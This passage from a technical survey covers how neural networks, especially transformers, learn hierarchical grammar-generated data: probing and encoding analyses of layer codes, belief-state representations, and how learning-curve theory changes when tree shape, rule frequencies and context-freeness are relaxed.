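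They then found that 15 heads per layer are enough for an approximation that tracks only the most frequent symbols and compresses their probabilities. On English text, this version had a sentence-level parsing score of 71.3 out of 100, compared with 78.8 for the full algorithm and less than 40 for a simple rule that always branches to the right. A model as wide as BERT could therefore implement a useful approximation, but the construction still needs about 50 layers.

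Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, reduced the depth for binary grammars with a construction in which the number of layers grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. They also trained ordinary left-to-right transformers and found that early layers collected local patterns, which later layers combined into a compact summary for predicting the next token. The trained models' predictions and internal representations closely resembled those of the construction. Parley notes that these experiments used a fixed tree.

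Logarithmic depth is natural for such trees, because their number of levels grows with the logarithm of their length. For general grammars, *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) points out that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can recognise every context-free language. It proves that repeating some layers is enough if the number of repeats grows with the logarithm of the input length and the network also gets a number of blank tokens that grows as the sixth power of that length. Needing so many blank tokens makes the construction impractical for long texts.

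Parley's experiments compare networks trained on fixed and varying trees. When every training sentence had the same tree, a three-layer transformer learned the depth-3 grammar completely. After layer $k$, a linear probe at the last position could already make the best prediction possible from the lowest $k$ levels of rules. This is what one would expect if the network processed the tree from the bottom up, with no downward pass.

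Networks trained on varying trees were organised differently. In both the 6-layer and 12-layer transformers, the highest latent variable that Parley probed became readable around the middle of the network. The prediction of the last token then improved gradually through the second half. Parley interprets the two halves as an inside pass and an outside pass. When trees vary, a group of tokens can look valid by coincidence, and the network has to use the rest of the sentence to reject it.

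A three-layer network no longer reached the optimal loss, even after Parley made it wider, tried different optimiser settings and trained it for about ten million steps. Parley conjectures from this that the grammar requires at least four layers. Six-layer networks trained more reliably, and increasing the depth to 12 made almost no further difference.

### Does a trained network run the algorithm?

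These constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but training might find other weights that make the same predictions. Zhao and colleagues proved that the inside-outside algorithm gives the lowest possible masked-token loss on text from a probabilistic context-free grammar. Any method that calculates the same probabilities has the same loss, so a low loss doesn't identify the algorithm. They also trained masked-token models on text generated from an English-like grammar. Probes recovered approximate parse trees from these models, along with quantities correlated with the algorithm's span probabilities. The correlation is closer to evidence of the algorithm, because span probabilities are intermediate results that the models weren't trained to output.

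Garnier-Brun and colleagues' networks match belief propagation even on data where it is the wrong method, which rules out many shortcuts. The probes and attention maps both show that the network works up the tree roughly one level per layer. These results fit their construction, which they describe as a plausible implementation, not an exact account of the trained network. Networks with three layers classified the root almost as efficiently as those with four, so a separate layer for each level isn't essential.

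Schulz and colleagues give two reasons for caution. They trained transformers on the same Python-like grammar from 30 random starting points and compared their activations on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. In two-layer models, the average similarity between attention layers was only about 0.25. Training first on one subgrammar for 20 passes raised it to about 0.30, which shows that the internal solution depends partly on the order of the training data.

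They also tested a small transformer on nested parentheses. Its errors stayed low when the text got longer without deeper nesting, but grew as the nesting deepened, although the correct probabilities for the next token were the same in every test. The network had a very low loss on typical strings, where deep nesting is rare, but it hadn't learned a procedure that works at every depth. The trees in a random hierarchy model all have the same depth, so they can't reveal this kind of failure.

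A direct test would change an intermediate result inside the network and check whether the prediction changes as it would in the algorithm. For example, one could replace the activations that encode a level-2 symbol with those for another symbol, then compare the network's output with that of belief propagation given the same replacement. The synonym exchanges in the previous section change the input instead, so they show what a layer responds to but not how later layers use that information.

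Sharma, Dawes and Raval, in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, intervened in this way on transformers trained on balanced brackets. The nesting depth, the most recent unclosed bracket and the distance between brackets could all be read from the network, but they affected its predictions differently. Garnier-Brun and colleagues, like Parley, relied on probes, attention maps and comparisons of outputs. Their evidence that the latent variables can be read from the networks is therefore much stronger than their evidence that the networks use these variables as the algorithm would.

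## When a variable can be read from a layer but is not encoded there

A linear probe can succeed on a latent variable that the network never computed, because the variables of a tree are correlated. Suppose a layer trained on the hand-worked grammar only copies the first token. If that token is a, its parent must be P or Q, because only ab and ac start with a. A probe on this layer can therefore rule out R, even though the layer does not compute the parent.

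Cagnetta and Acevedo avoid this problem by reversing the regression that a probe uses to predict one variable from the activation. They predict the activation from all the variables of the tree at once and measure how much of it each variable accounts for. Neuroscientists make the same distinction between decoding and encoding. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* notes that a decoder can use any brain activity that correlates with a feature of a sound, even if that activity doesn't explicitly encode the feature.

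### Codes and probes

In the running example at depth 5, the tree has 32 tokens and 31 latent variables, so 63 nodes in all. Let $\phi$ be the activation at one layer and position, and let $e_Z$ be the one-hot vector of node $Z$, both with their averages subtracted. Cagnetta and Acevedo fit

$$\phi = \sum_Z A_Z\, e_Z + \epsilon .$$

The matrix $A_Z$ is the code of $Z$. It contributes one vector to the activation for each of the 32 values that $Z$ can take. The strength of the code is the share of the activation's variance that this contribution makes up,

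$$S_Z = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert A_Z e_Z\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi\rVert^2}.$$

The residual $\epsilon$ contains whatever no sum of single-variable terms can express, such as a response to a particular combination of two symbols.

When an activation depends only on the first token, $\phi = g(X_1)$, the term for $X_1$ fits it exactly, leaving nothing for the parent's term to fit. By a standard regression theorem, we can get the parent's code by subtracting from the parent's one-hot vector everything that the other 62 nodes can predict linearly, then regressing the activation on the remainder. That remainder is uncorrelated with $X_1$, so the parent's code is zero.

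A probe for the parent gets a positive score even when the layer encodes only the parent's children. The usual score is $R^2$, the fraction of the variable's variance that the probe recovers. In the running example, the grammar has 256 possible pairs of tokens, so a function of the pair can vary in 255 independent ways, and 31 of them involve only the first token. Random rules spread the parent's variance about evenly over all 255, so the first token alone should give an $R^2$ of about 31/255, or 12%. A layer that encodes both tokens separately should give about 62/255, or 24%. Cagnetta and Acevedo report an $R^2$ of 11 to 23% for a parent wherever its children are encoded. A score in this range is therefore no evidence that the layer has computed the parent.

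The codes are unique only if no node can be written as a sum of functions that each depend on one other node. The hand-worked grammar fails this condition because a linear unit can separate Q from P and R by adding one number per token, as shown in an earlier section. The running example has eight rules per symbol and no such unit.

A probe can also score highly on a weakly encoded variable. At some positions in layer 3, a probe can read the symbol above tokens 1 to 8 almost perfectly, although the symbol's code makes up less than 10% of the variance. A weak code is enough for the probe if it has directions that other variables don't use. A code's strength, meaning its share of the activation variance, may therefore be a poor measure of how much the variable matters for the output.

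Near the start of a sentence, a probe score doesn't show whether a layer encodes a variable. The first token has only 32 possible values and the first pair only 256, while each activation has 768 numbers. A linear probe has more adjustable weights than cases to fit, so it can generally read any function of the first two tokens, even from an untrained layer. At later positions, a probe can still partly recover many variables from an untrained layer, as Allen-Zhu and Li's control showed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from ordinary text, in which a simple probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The paper recommends repeating every analysis of this kind on a randomised network.

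### What each layer contains

Cagnetta and Acevedo applied their regression to the five-layer transformer described earlier. They fitted the codes on about 262,000 sentences and evaluated them on 65,536 others, which limits the noise in a code's strength to about 0.01% of the variance.

The simplest expectation is that each layer resolves one level of the tree and that each symbol first appears at the last token of its span. The table names each node by its span, so [3] is token 3 and [1–2] is the parent of tokens 1 and 2. It shows the percentage of the variance that each code accounts for, omitting codes below 5%.

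| Position | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [1] 100 | [1] 100 | [1] 100 | [1] 100 | [1] 100 |
| 2 | [1–2] 99 | [1–2] 100 | [1–2] 100 | [1–2] 100 | [1–2] 100 |
| 3 | [3] 92, [1–2] 5 | [1–2] 49, [3] 34 | [1–2] 41, [3] 34 | [3] 34, [1–2] 20, [4] 6 | [3] 13, [1–2] 7, [4] 6 |
| 4 | [3–4] 95 | [1–4] 99 | [1–4] 99 | [1–4] 99 | [1–4] 99 |
| 5 | [5] 100 | [5] 100 | [1–4] 70, [5] 27 | [5] 53, [1–4] 29 | [5] 57 |
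| 6 | [5–6] 99 | [5–6] 100 | [5–6] 40, [1–4] 36 | [5–6] 29, [1–4] 14, [7–8] 9 | [5–6] 21, [7–8] 11, [1–4] 6 |
| 7 | [7] 92 | [5–6] 43, [7] 40 | [7] 28, [5–6] 25, [1–4] 16 | [7] 33, [5–6] 13, [1–4] 8 | [8] 18, [7] 7 |
| 8 | [7–8] 92, [8] 5 | [5–8] 79 | [1–8] 83, [5–8] 10 | [1–8] 83, [5–8] 10 | [1–8] 84, [5–8] 7 |

Position 1 contains token 1 in every layer because the model has no other input at that point. In layer 1, odd positions contain mainly the current token, and even positions contain the parent of the pair just completed. At position 2, the parent has replaced both tokens almost entirely, but no information needed for later predictions is lost.

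Layer 2 adds the level-2 symbol [1–4] at position 4. At position 3, it also contains [1–2] next to token 3. A level-2 rule connects these two, so if each layer adds one level, the connection should appear only in layer 2. Layer 3 continues the pattern by adding [1–8] at position 8, and it still contains [1–4] at positions 5 to 7.

One level per layer describes layers 1 and 2 well, but later layers only roughly, as positions further along the sentence show. Layer 3 already contains some of what the pattern assigns to layer 4. It retains [1–8] at positions 9 and 10 (71% and 42%) and has a partial code for [1–16] at positions 12 to 15, before that span is complete. Layer 4 should then contain mainly [1–16] at position 16, but this code accounts for only 7.5% of the variance, compared with 29% for [13–16] and 22% for [9–12]. The code for [1–16] doesn't peak until layer 5, where it reaches 31.5%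 at position 20.

Tokens that the model has not yet read also take up a larger share of the last two layers. At position 30, the symbol for the unseen pair [31–32] takes up 18% of layer 4 and 51% of layer 5, while the pair just completed takes up only 8% of layer 5. The residual also grows, exceeding 30% at two thirds of the positions in layer 5.

A network may use a variable even when no code for it is found. Using [1–16] lowers the best possible loss on token 32 from 0.201 to 0.156 nats, and the model reaches 0.156. Yet at position 31, where the model makes this prediction, neither layer 4 nor layer 5 has a code for [1–16] that accounts for more than 0.05% of the variance. The prediction depends only on layer 5's activation at that position, so the activation must contain the information. It is probably in the residual, combined with other variables.

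### How long a code lasts

The model can infer the symbol [1–4] at position 4 and needs it to predict tokens 5 to 8. At position 8 it can infer [1–8], which replaces both [1–4] and [5–8] for predicting later tokens. The code of [1–4] should therefore last from position 4, where its span ends, to position 7, just before its parent's span ends. In general, a left-hand child's code should last for as many positions as its span has tokens. A right-hand child's span ends together with its parent's, so the model can replace its code immediately.

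Cagnetta and Acevedo call this persistence and measure its effect with the autocorrelation of a layer's activations. They standardise the activations at each position to have mean 0 and an average squared length of 1, then compute

$$c_\ell(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^{(\ell)}_{T-\tau}\cdot\phi^{(\ell)}_{T}\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the layer, $T$ a reference position and $\tau$ the lag, or distance back from it. If the activations were one-hot tokens, this would measure how often the two tokens coincide beyond chance, up to a constant. For a trained layer, the autocorrelation is large if the layer encodes the same variable at both positions along the same directions.

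The code regression splits the autocorrelation into three parts. Same-node terms come from persistence, meaning that one variable has a code at both positions. Cross-node terms come from different variables that are correlated through the grammar. The rest comes from the residuals.

The experiment's reference position was 31, the last token the model reads. The left-hand symbols that should persist there include [29–30], [25–28] and [17–24], which become known at positions 30, 28 and 24. These positions are at lags 1, 3 and 7, so the autocorrelation should drop just after each of those lags. In layer 4, the autocorrelation fell by a factor of 7 between lags 3 and 4, and by a factor of 13 between lags 7 and 8.

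Even a code that has nearly vanished can produce a visible plateau. In layer 3, the code of [17–24] accounts for 90% of the variance at position 24 but only 2.6% at position 31. If the code points in the same directions at both positions, its contribution at lag 7 can be as large as $\sqrt{0.90\times0.026}$, or about 0.15.

In layer 4, all the codes together account for roughly 55 to 95% of the measured autocorrelation up to lag 7. Cagnetta and Acevedo fitted the codes at each position separately, so the calculation didn't use the correlations it was meant to explain. The three persistent symbols alone account for 74 to 83% at lags 4 to 7, but only 32 to 52% at lags 1 to 3, where the residual contributes 30 to 44%. Persistence therefore explains the positions of the steps better than the height of the first plateau.

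The plateaus also appeared one after another during training. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured layer 4 at four checkpoints, one for each of steps 2 to 5 of next-token learning:

| Step $k$ | Training updates | Loss on token 32 | Predicted loss | Autocorrelation of layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,048 | 0.990 | 0.945 | only lag 1 stands out |
| 3 | 23,552 | 0.392 | 0.387 | plateau at lags 1 to 3, with lag 3 still low |
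| 4 | 93,184 | 0.202 | 0.201 | plateau at lags 4 to 7 appears |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 0.156 | 0.156 | plateau at lags 4 to 7 settles at its final height |

Before training, the curve was flat because attention was almost uniform. Every position received an average of its context, so activations were similar at any distance. Training removed this shared component, and plateaus formed at short distances first, then at longer ones.

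Each plateau appeared at the step where the model started using the corresponding symbol to predict token 32. For example, at step 3 the model uses the last seven tokens, which include the span [25–28], and the plateau up to lag 3 comes from the symbol for that span. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest that the model starts to retain a variable while it is learning the variable's parent, but they would need to fit codes at the intermediate checkpoints to test this.

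These results come from one grammar and one training run. The general pattern follows from the tree, but the exact percentages and how computation is divided between layers 3 and 4 could differ in another run. The autocorrelation misses a variable if the model encodes it along different directions at different positions. But researchers can calculate it without knowing the latent variables, so it also applies to language models trained on natural text.

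### Beliefs about unfinished spans

Before a span ends, a model can usually have only a probability distribution over the symbol above it. The sequence ccca in the hand-worked grammar shows how this distribution changes. The entries give the probabilities of P, Q and R, in that order:

| Tokens read | Left-hand symbol | Right-hand symbol |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| c | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
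| cc | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| ccc | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The left-hand symbol becomes certain when its span ends, and it stays certain afterward. Cagnetta and Acevedo point out that a persistent code corresponds to a belief that no longer changes.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied such distributions for hidden Markov models. In these models a hidden state changes at random at every step and emits a token as it does so. The belief state is the probability distribution over hidden states given the tokens so far. If it is the row vector $\eta$, then after token $x$ it becomes

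$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one state to another. The vector $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. In Mess3, one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the reachable points form a fractal. They trained a transformer to predict the next token of Mess3 and fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations to the belief states. The map reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the belief states among the contexts, the map sent every context to the centre of the triangle, so linear regression would not have produced the fractal from just any set of activations.

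In a second process, many different belief states give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later tokens. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$), so the network had kept information that would become useful only later. No single layer contained the full geometry, which appeared only when Shai and colleagues combined the activations of all layers. Their processes had only three to five hidden states, and they didn't test whether the network updates its beliefs by the formula above.

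Belief states may explain part of the large residuals in the random hierarchy model. At position 3, the correct belief about [3–4] is the product of the evidence from token 3 and the evidence from [1–2], rescaled. A sum of separate codes generally can't represent such a product. The residual at position 3 in layer 5 is 67%, the highest in the network. Cagnetta and Acevedo regressed on the true symbols, not beliefs, so this explanation is untested.

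A similar limit applies to attention. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) examined a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. Its attention layer started from the average distribution over hidden states and added a separate correction for each token in the context. This produced a different fractal from that of the true belief states. The activations matched the correct geometry only after the feed-forward layer.

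A joint distribution over many hidden variables would take far too much space. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent hidden processes whose outputs were merged into a single token. The joint distribution varies in 242 dimensions, but separate beliefs about the five processes need only ten in total. In the trained network, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance. When added noise made the beliefs about the processes depend on each other, networks still compressed their representations to about ten dimensions first and expanded them later.

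Separate beliefs aren't enough for a random hierarchy model, because its symbols constrain each other. After the first c in the table above, multiplying the two separate beliefs gives the pair PP a probability of $1/2\times1/4 = 1/8$, but the grammar forbids PP. If a network learns in the same order as those of Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, it might start with separate beliefs and learn the constraints afterwards.

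Researchers have since looked for belief states in less artificial settings, where probes show the same weakness. For example, *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports on a model trained on text with an eight-state hidden variable. A linear map recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.49 and identified the current state correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. But a control model that didn't track these beliefs also allowed better-than-chance guesses of the state.

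In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open language models with long sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear maps recovered the belief states with peak $R^2$ values between 0.83 and 0.99. For most types of process, however, scores were also surprisingly high on control sequences whose tokens were independent or depended only on the previous token.

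Balcells and colleagues therefore also changed the activations. When they replaced the part encoding the current belief state with the part encoding another, the model's predictions moved towards those implied by the new state. Inserting a random belief state didn't have this effect. This is stronger evidence than a probe score that the models use the information that the linear maps recovered. But a belief state also determines the next-token probabilities, so the intervention may have worked by changing only those. They could not establish whether the rest of the belief state affects later predictions.

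## What changes when the model's assumptions are relaxed

Real data violate most of the assumptions that make random hierarchy models easy to calculate with. Sentences of equal length differ in structure, a phrase can have several readings, some constructions are far more common than others, and the parts of an object can shift within a photograph. Researchers have relaxed most of these assumptions one at a time. Some of the earlier results hold almost unchanged, while others need a new formula or have no replacement yet.

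### Trees of varying shape

In a fixed tree, every tuple starts at a known position, and all the threshold formulas rely on this. Parley and colleagues dropped this condition in their work on uniform-depth languages, so called because every token is still exactly $L$ levels below the root. In these grammars, each symbol has $m_2$ rules with two children and $m_3$ rules with three, and a node has two children with probability $p_2$. At depth 3, a sentence has between 8 and 27 tokens, and a sentence of 15 tokens can have any of 63 tree shapes.

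The grammar allows a fraction $f$ of all pairs and, in the experiments, the same fraction of all triples, so $m_2 = fv$ and $m_3 = fv^2$. Each allowed tuple still has only one parent. But an allowed pair can also occur inside a triple, which makes the text ambiguous. Suppose that Q in the hand-worked grammar could also expand into the triples abb and bcc:

- In abbac, the first two tokens look like an expansion of P. That reading fails because no symbol expands into the remaining bac. The only valid reading is abb and ac, which gives QQ and the root Z.
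- In abbcc, two readings work. Splitting it into abb and cc gives QP and the root Y, while ab and bcc give PQ and the root X.

The ambiguity in abbac is local, since the rest of the sentence resolves it. English has similar ambiguities, such as in a sentence that begins "The complex houses", where "houses" may be the verb. The ambiguity in abbcc is global, and no learner can be sure of the root.

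Parley and colleagues estimate when global ambiguity becomes common. The number of possible trees roughly doubles with each node above the tokens, while the chance that a random string fits a given tree is multiplied by $f$ for each node. In long sentences, rival trees should therefore be rare if $f < 1/2$ and common if $f > 1/2$. The estimate ignores rival trees that reuse parts of the correct one, but in exact calculations for $v = 16$, uncertainty about the root also grew as $f$ increased.

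### Finding the tuples from local statistics

A learner now has to discover where the tuples are as well as which ones are synonyms. Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that does both, using only sentences and their root labels:

1. For each pair of symbols, measure how its appearance anywhere in a sentence correlates with each root label. True siblings have the strongest correlations, while neighbours from different tuples have much weaker ones. Keep the strong pairs and sort them into $v$ groups with matching correlations, one group per parent.
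2. Measure the same correlations for triples, and subtract the part that comes from valid pairs inside them. Assign each triple that still has a strong correlation to the group of pairs it matches best.
3. Mark every stretch of text that these rules could have produced, including false matches. Treat the marked stretches as symbols and repeat one level up. At the top, count only combinations that cover the whole sentence.

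They proved that the algorithm recovers all the rules from exact correlations when the vocabulary is very large, because the false matches then contribute too little to matter. They also calculated how many sentences it takes to estimate the correlations well enough, and conjectured that deep networks need about the same number:

$$P^* \simeq \left(\frac{2}{p_2^2}\right)^{L-1} v\, m_3\, m_2^{\,L-1}.$$

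The triples at the bottom take the most data because there are so many of them. Their correlation with the root comes mainly from branches where every higher node has two children, since there are fewer two-child rules to average over. The factor in brackets reflects how much the other branches dilute these, and equals 8 when $p_2 = 1/2$.

With the running example's $v = 32$ and $f = 1/4$, a symbol has 8 two-child rules and 256 three-child rules. At depth 3, the formula gives a requirement of about 34 million sentences, compared with 16,384 for the fixed tree. Dilution accounts for a factor of 64 and the larger number of rules for a factor of 32. Varying trees therefore make the task much harder, but the requirement is still a power of the typical sentence length, with an exponent of about 4.5 instead of 3, so the curse of dimensionality does not return.

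Parley and colleagues tested the formula on convolutional networks whose windows cover four positions and move two at a time. They varied $v$ at three levels of ambiguity. The formula predicts that the required training-set size grows as $v^2$ when $f = 1/v$, and as $v^5$ when $f = 1/4$ and $L = 3$. In both cases, dividing the training-set sizes by the prediction aligned the learning curves for different $v$. At $f = 0.6$ and $0.8$, where many sentences are globally ambiguous, the scaling still held at depth 2, and the loss levelled off at the best possible value.

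A transformer also followed the prediction, as did a network with the two branching numbers built in. At depth 3, this network needed fewer training examples than the transformer by a large constant factor, with the convolutional network in between. The comparison of architectures used only $f = 1/v$, where each symbol has a single two-child rule and the factor $m_2^{L-1}$ equals 1, so the evidence for that factor comes only from convolutional networks.

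The theory covers classification, and Parley and colleagues leave next-token prediction for later work. The theory also requires every token to have the same depth, so it excludes recursion, in which a clause can contain another clause.

### Tuples with several possible parents

Uniform-depth grammars keep the constraint that no tuple has two parents. DeGiuli (2018), in *Random Language Model*, studied grammars without this constraint. In these grammars, every hidden symbol can expand into every pair of hidden symbols, and each of these rules has a random positive weight. A parameter that acts like a temperature controls how much the weights vary. At high temperature the weights are nearly equal and the text is indistinguishable from noise, but at low temperature a few rules dominate and the text becomes structured.

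The noise comes from averaging over parents. The probability of a pair of siblings is the sum of the contributions from all the symbols that could have produced it. If there are 100 possible parents and each contribution typically deviates from the average by 100%, the deviations partly cancel and the total deviates by only about 10%. With more hidden symbols, the deviations cancel more completely and siblings become nearly independent. In a random hierarchy model the deviations don't cancel, because each pair has at most one parent.

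*Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) calculates where structure appears when the number of hidden symbols $N$ is very large. The results are given in terms of a rescaled temperature $x$, equal to the original temperature parameter times $\log N$. Siblings are independent above $x = 1$ and correlated below it, but all symbols remain equally common until $x$ falls to $1/2$. At $x = 1/8$ the grammar freezes into a small set of heavily used rules, and the entropy per symbol no longer grows with $N$.

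Nakaishi and Hukushima (2021), in *Absence of Phase Transition in Random Language Model*, had argued that the model has no such transitions. The conclusions may differ because Giorlandino and colleagues lower the temperature as they add symbols. Either way, sufficiently unequal weights can preserve correlations without unambiguity. These studies describe the text but don't calculate how much of it a network would need.

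### Common and rare rules

The original model gives all $m$ rules of a symbol the same probability, which is why classification error drops sharply at a single training-set size. Word frequencies in natural text instead follow a power law. In *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, Cagnetta and colleagues therefore gave the $k$-th most common rule a probability $q_k$ proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$, at only one level of the tree. With a larger $a$, the common rules take up more of the total probability.

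If the unequal rules are at the bottom, a rare tuple appears in fewer examples. Its association with the class shrinks in proportion to $q_k$, while the sampling noise shrinks only as $\sqrt{q_k}$. Each rule therefore has its own threshold,

$$P_k = \frac{v\,m^{L-1}}{q_k},$$

which reduces to the old $v m^L$ when $q_k = 1/m$. The earlier example with $v = m = 8$, $s = 2$ and $L = 3$ had a single threshold of 4,096. With $a = 1$ the thresholds spread out:

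| Rule rank $k$ | Probability | Examples needed | Predicted error once learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 782 | 82% |
| 2 | 16% | 3,128 | 55% |
| 4 | 4% | 12,513 | 25% |
| 8 | 1% | 50,051 | 0% |

The last column assumes that a network classifies a sequence correctly only if it has learned the rules behind all four of its pairs. This is reasonable here because $f = 1$, so one misread pair usually changes the root. When $f$ is smaller, the other pairs are sometimes enough to identify the root.

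With many rules per symbol, the error eventually falls as a power law,

$$\varepsilon(P) \simeq s^{L-1}\left(\frac{P}{v\,m^{L-1}}\right)^{-a/(1+a)}.$$

The hierarchy determines how much data the network needs before the power law begins, and the rule frequencies determine its slope. Hutter's 2021 theory of pure memorisation has the same exponent, but memorising whole sequences can't explain the exponent here because each sequence is far too rare. Convolutional networks of depth 3 on grammars with $L = 2$ closely followed the predicted curves for several values of $a$ and $m$. The curve was also similar when the rules with unequal frequencies were at the upper level.

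In next-token prediction, by contrast, the long-run exponent stays the same. The threshold for a rule at step $\ell \ge 2$ is

$$P_{\ell,k} = \frac{v\,m^{2\ell-3}}{(1-f)\,q_k\sum_j q_j^2}.$$

The threshold still grows by a factor of $m^2$ with each level, and each step still shrinks the gap between the loss and its floor by the same factor. In the running example with $a = 1$, the second step spreads from about 1,100 to 72,000 sequences and the third from 72,000 to 4.6 million. The steps in the loss curve should therefore blur together, while the curve's overall slope stays the same.

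The predicted slope held for transformers trained on the running example's grammar at depth 4, from equal rule probabilities to the extreme where each level-1 symbol has only one rule. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the same result when rule probabilities are unequal at every level, but they didn't test this.

### Informative symbols that can move

In the original model, moving a token by one place usually changes its meaning, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog if its ears move slightly. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, by Tomasini and Wyart, allows such small shifts by surrounding each informative symbol with $s_0$ blanks. With $s_0 = 1$ and a blank written as a dot, the pair `ab` can appear as `a.b.`, `a..b`, `.ab.` or `.a.b`. Blanks expand into more blanks, so at depth 3 only 8 of the 64 positions contain information.

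The classification law keeps its form but gains a factor that depends on the architecture. With $s_0$ blanks per symbol, convolutional networks needed $(s_0+1)^2$ times as many examples at any depth, while locally connected networks, which don't share weights, needed $(s_0+1)^L$ times as many at depth $L$. For $s_0=1$, that is 4 times as many for a convolutional network, and 8 times at depth 3 or 32 times at depth 5 for a locally connected one.

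The larger factor has a simple explanation. A weight attached to one position receives a blank in all but a fraction $(s_0+1)^{-L}$ of the examples, so learning it takes correspondingly more examples. Tomasini and Wyart have no explanation for the square in the convolutional case.

Tomasini and Wyart also wanted to explain an observation about photographs. In 2021, Petrini and others compared common image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that those least sensitive to small smooth distortions had the lowest test error. To measure the equivalent in their model, Tomasini and Wyart shifted the informative symbols and used the same formula as for synonym sensitivity. Sensitivity to shifts, sensitivity to synonyms and test error all fell at the same training-set size. This happened in convolutional, locally connected and fully connected networks, and in standard image architectures.

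The three fall together because all shifted versions of a tuple, like all its synonyms, have the same parent and therefore the same correlation with the class. A network that groups tuples by this correlation learns to ignore shifts and synonym exchanges at the same time. On this account, insensitivity to shifts accompanies good performance because both come from learning the hierarchy. Testing this explanation on photographs would require a way to exchange synonyms in them. Tomasini and Wyart suggest using diffusion models, which can replace the small parts of an image while keeping the object.

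### Rules that depend on context

Some constructions in natural language don't fit a context-free grammar, whose rules apply to a symbol regardless of its surroundings. In Swiss German, a series of nouns can come before a series of verbs in matching order, so the links between nouns and verbs cross. A context-free grammar can produce links nested to any depth, but not an unlimited number of crossing links.

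Grouping synonyms by their correlations requires context-free rules. If a neighbouring word influenced the choice between two expansions of the same parent, the two expansions would correlate differently with the rest of the sequence, and a learner might not group them as synonyms. Belief propagation on the tree would also no longer be exact.

Theorists have begun to study random grammars with context-dependent rules. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) presents a model in which neighbouring symbols influence which replacements occur. The model has a phase transition and, with many possible symbols, produces word frequencies similar to those of natural language. It describes the statistics of the text it generates, but does not yet have a learning theory like that of the random hierarchy model.

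### When a simpler rule also fits

The theory predicts how much data a network needs to learn a tree, but not whether the network will learn it when a simpler rule fits the data equally well. In a random hierarchy model, the main alternative is to memorise long strings, which soon takes far more data than learning the tree. Natural language can have alternatives that need less data than memorisation.

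A standard test uses English questions. Turning "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" fits both a rule that moves the main auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the main auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while moving the first gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Researchers train a network only on questions that fit both rules, then test it on sentences where the results differ.

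Children reliably use the hierarchical rule, but *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) summarises the evidence that standard networks generally don't. The exceptions include networks given correct parse trees, those trained on very large text collections or on representations of meaning, and those that kept training long after their validation performance stopped improving.

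Training results also depend on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes an experiment that trained 80 transformers from different random starts in each setting. Their scores on the hierarchical test clustered around two values, so a single training run is weak evidence of what an architecture tends to learn.

DuSell and Cotterell gave networks a differentiable stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first retrieved, as in many parsing algorithms. The training data contained no parse trees. Transformers with a stack that can follow several possible parses at once generalised best. In one case, the network produced the whole question correctly 32% of the time on average, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work.

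More recent evidence comes from natural text. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) filtered Wikipedia to remove deeply nested sentences and those with another noun between subject and verb. The remaining text is mostly consistent with either of two rules, that the verb agrees with its subject or that it agrees with the nearest noun. They trained models the size of GPT-2 small in two stages, then tested whether the models preferred "the dogs near the donkey play" to "the dogs near the donkey plays".

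English models trained only on the filtered text chose correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Restoring the informative sentences in the first stage of training raised this to 61.5%. The same change added only 1.7 points when the first stage used German and 0.5 when it used Japanese. Transfer also failed between two stages of English when Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the words different token numbers in each stage. The models' knowledge of agreement was therefore closely tied to particular words and was not an abstract preference for trees.

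### Assumptions and results

| Assumption | Result affected | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tree | Examples needed for classification | Still a power of sentence length, but a larger one; no formula yet for next-token prediction |
| One parent per tuple | Correlations that reveal latent variables | Vanish in large grammars with nearly equal weights; survive if weights are unequal enough |
| Equally probable rules | Shape of the learning curve | Power law for classification; same exponent for next-token prediction |
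| Fixed positions | Examples needed for classification | Extra factor, independent of depth for convolutional networks |
| Context-free rules | Grouping of synonyms, exact inference | No learning theory yet |
| No simpler rule fits | Whether networks learn the tree | Standard networks often choose the simpler rule |

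## Token correlations and learning curves in natural text

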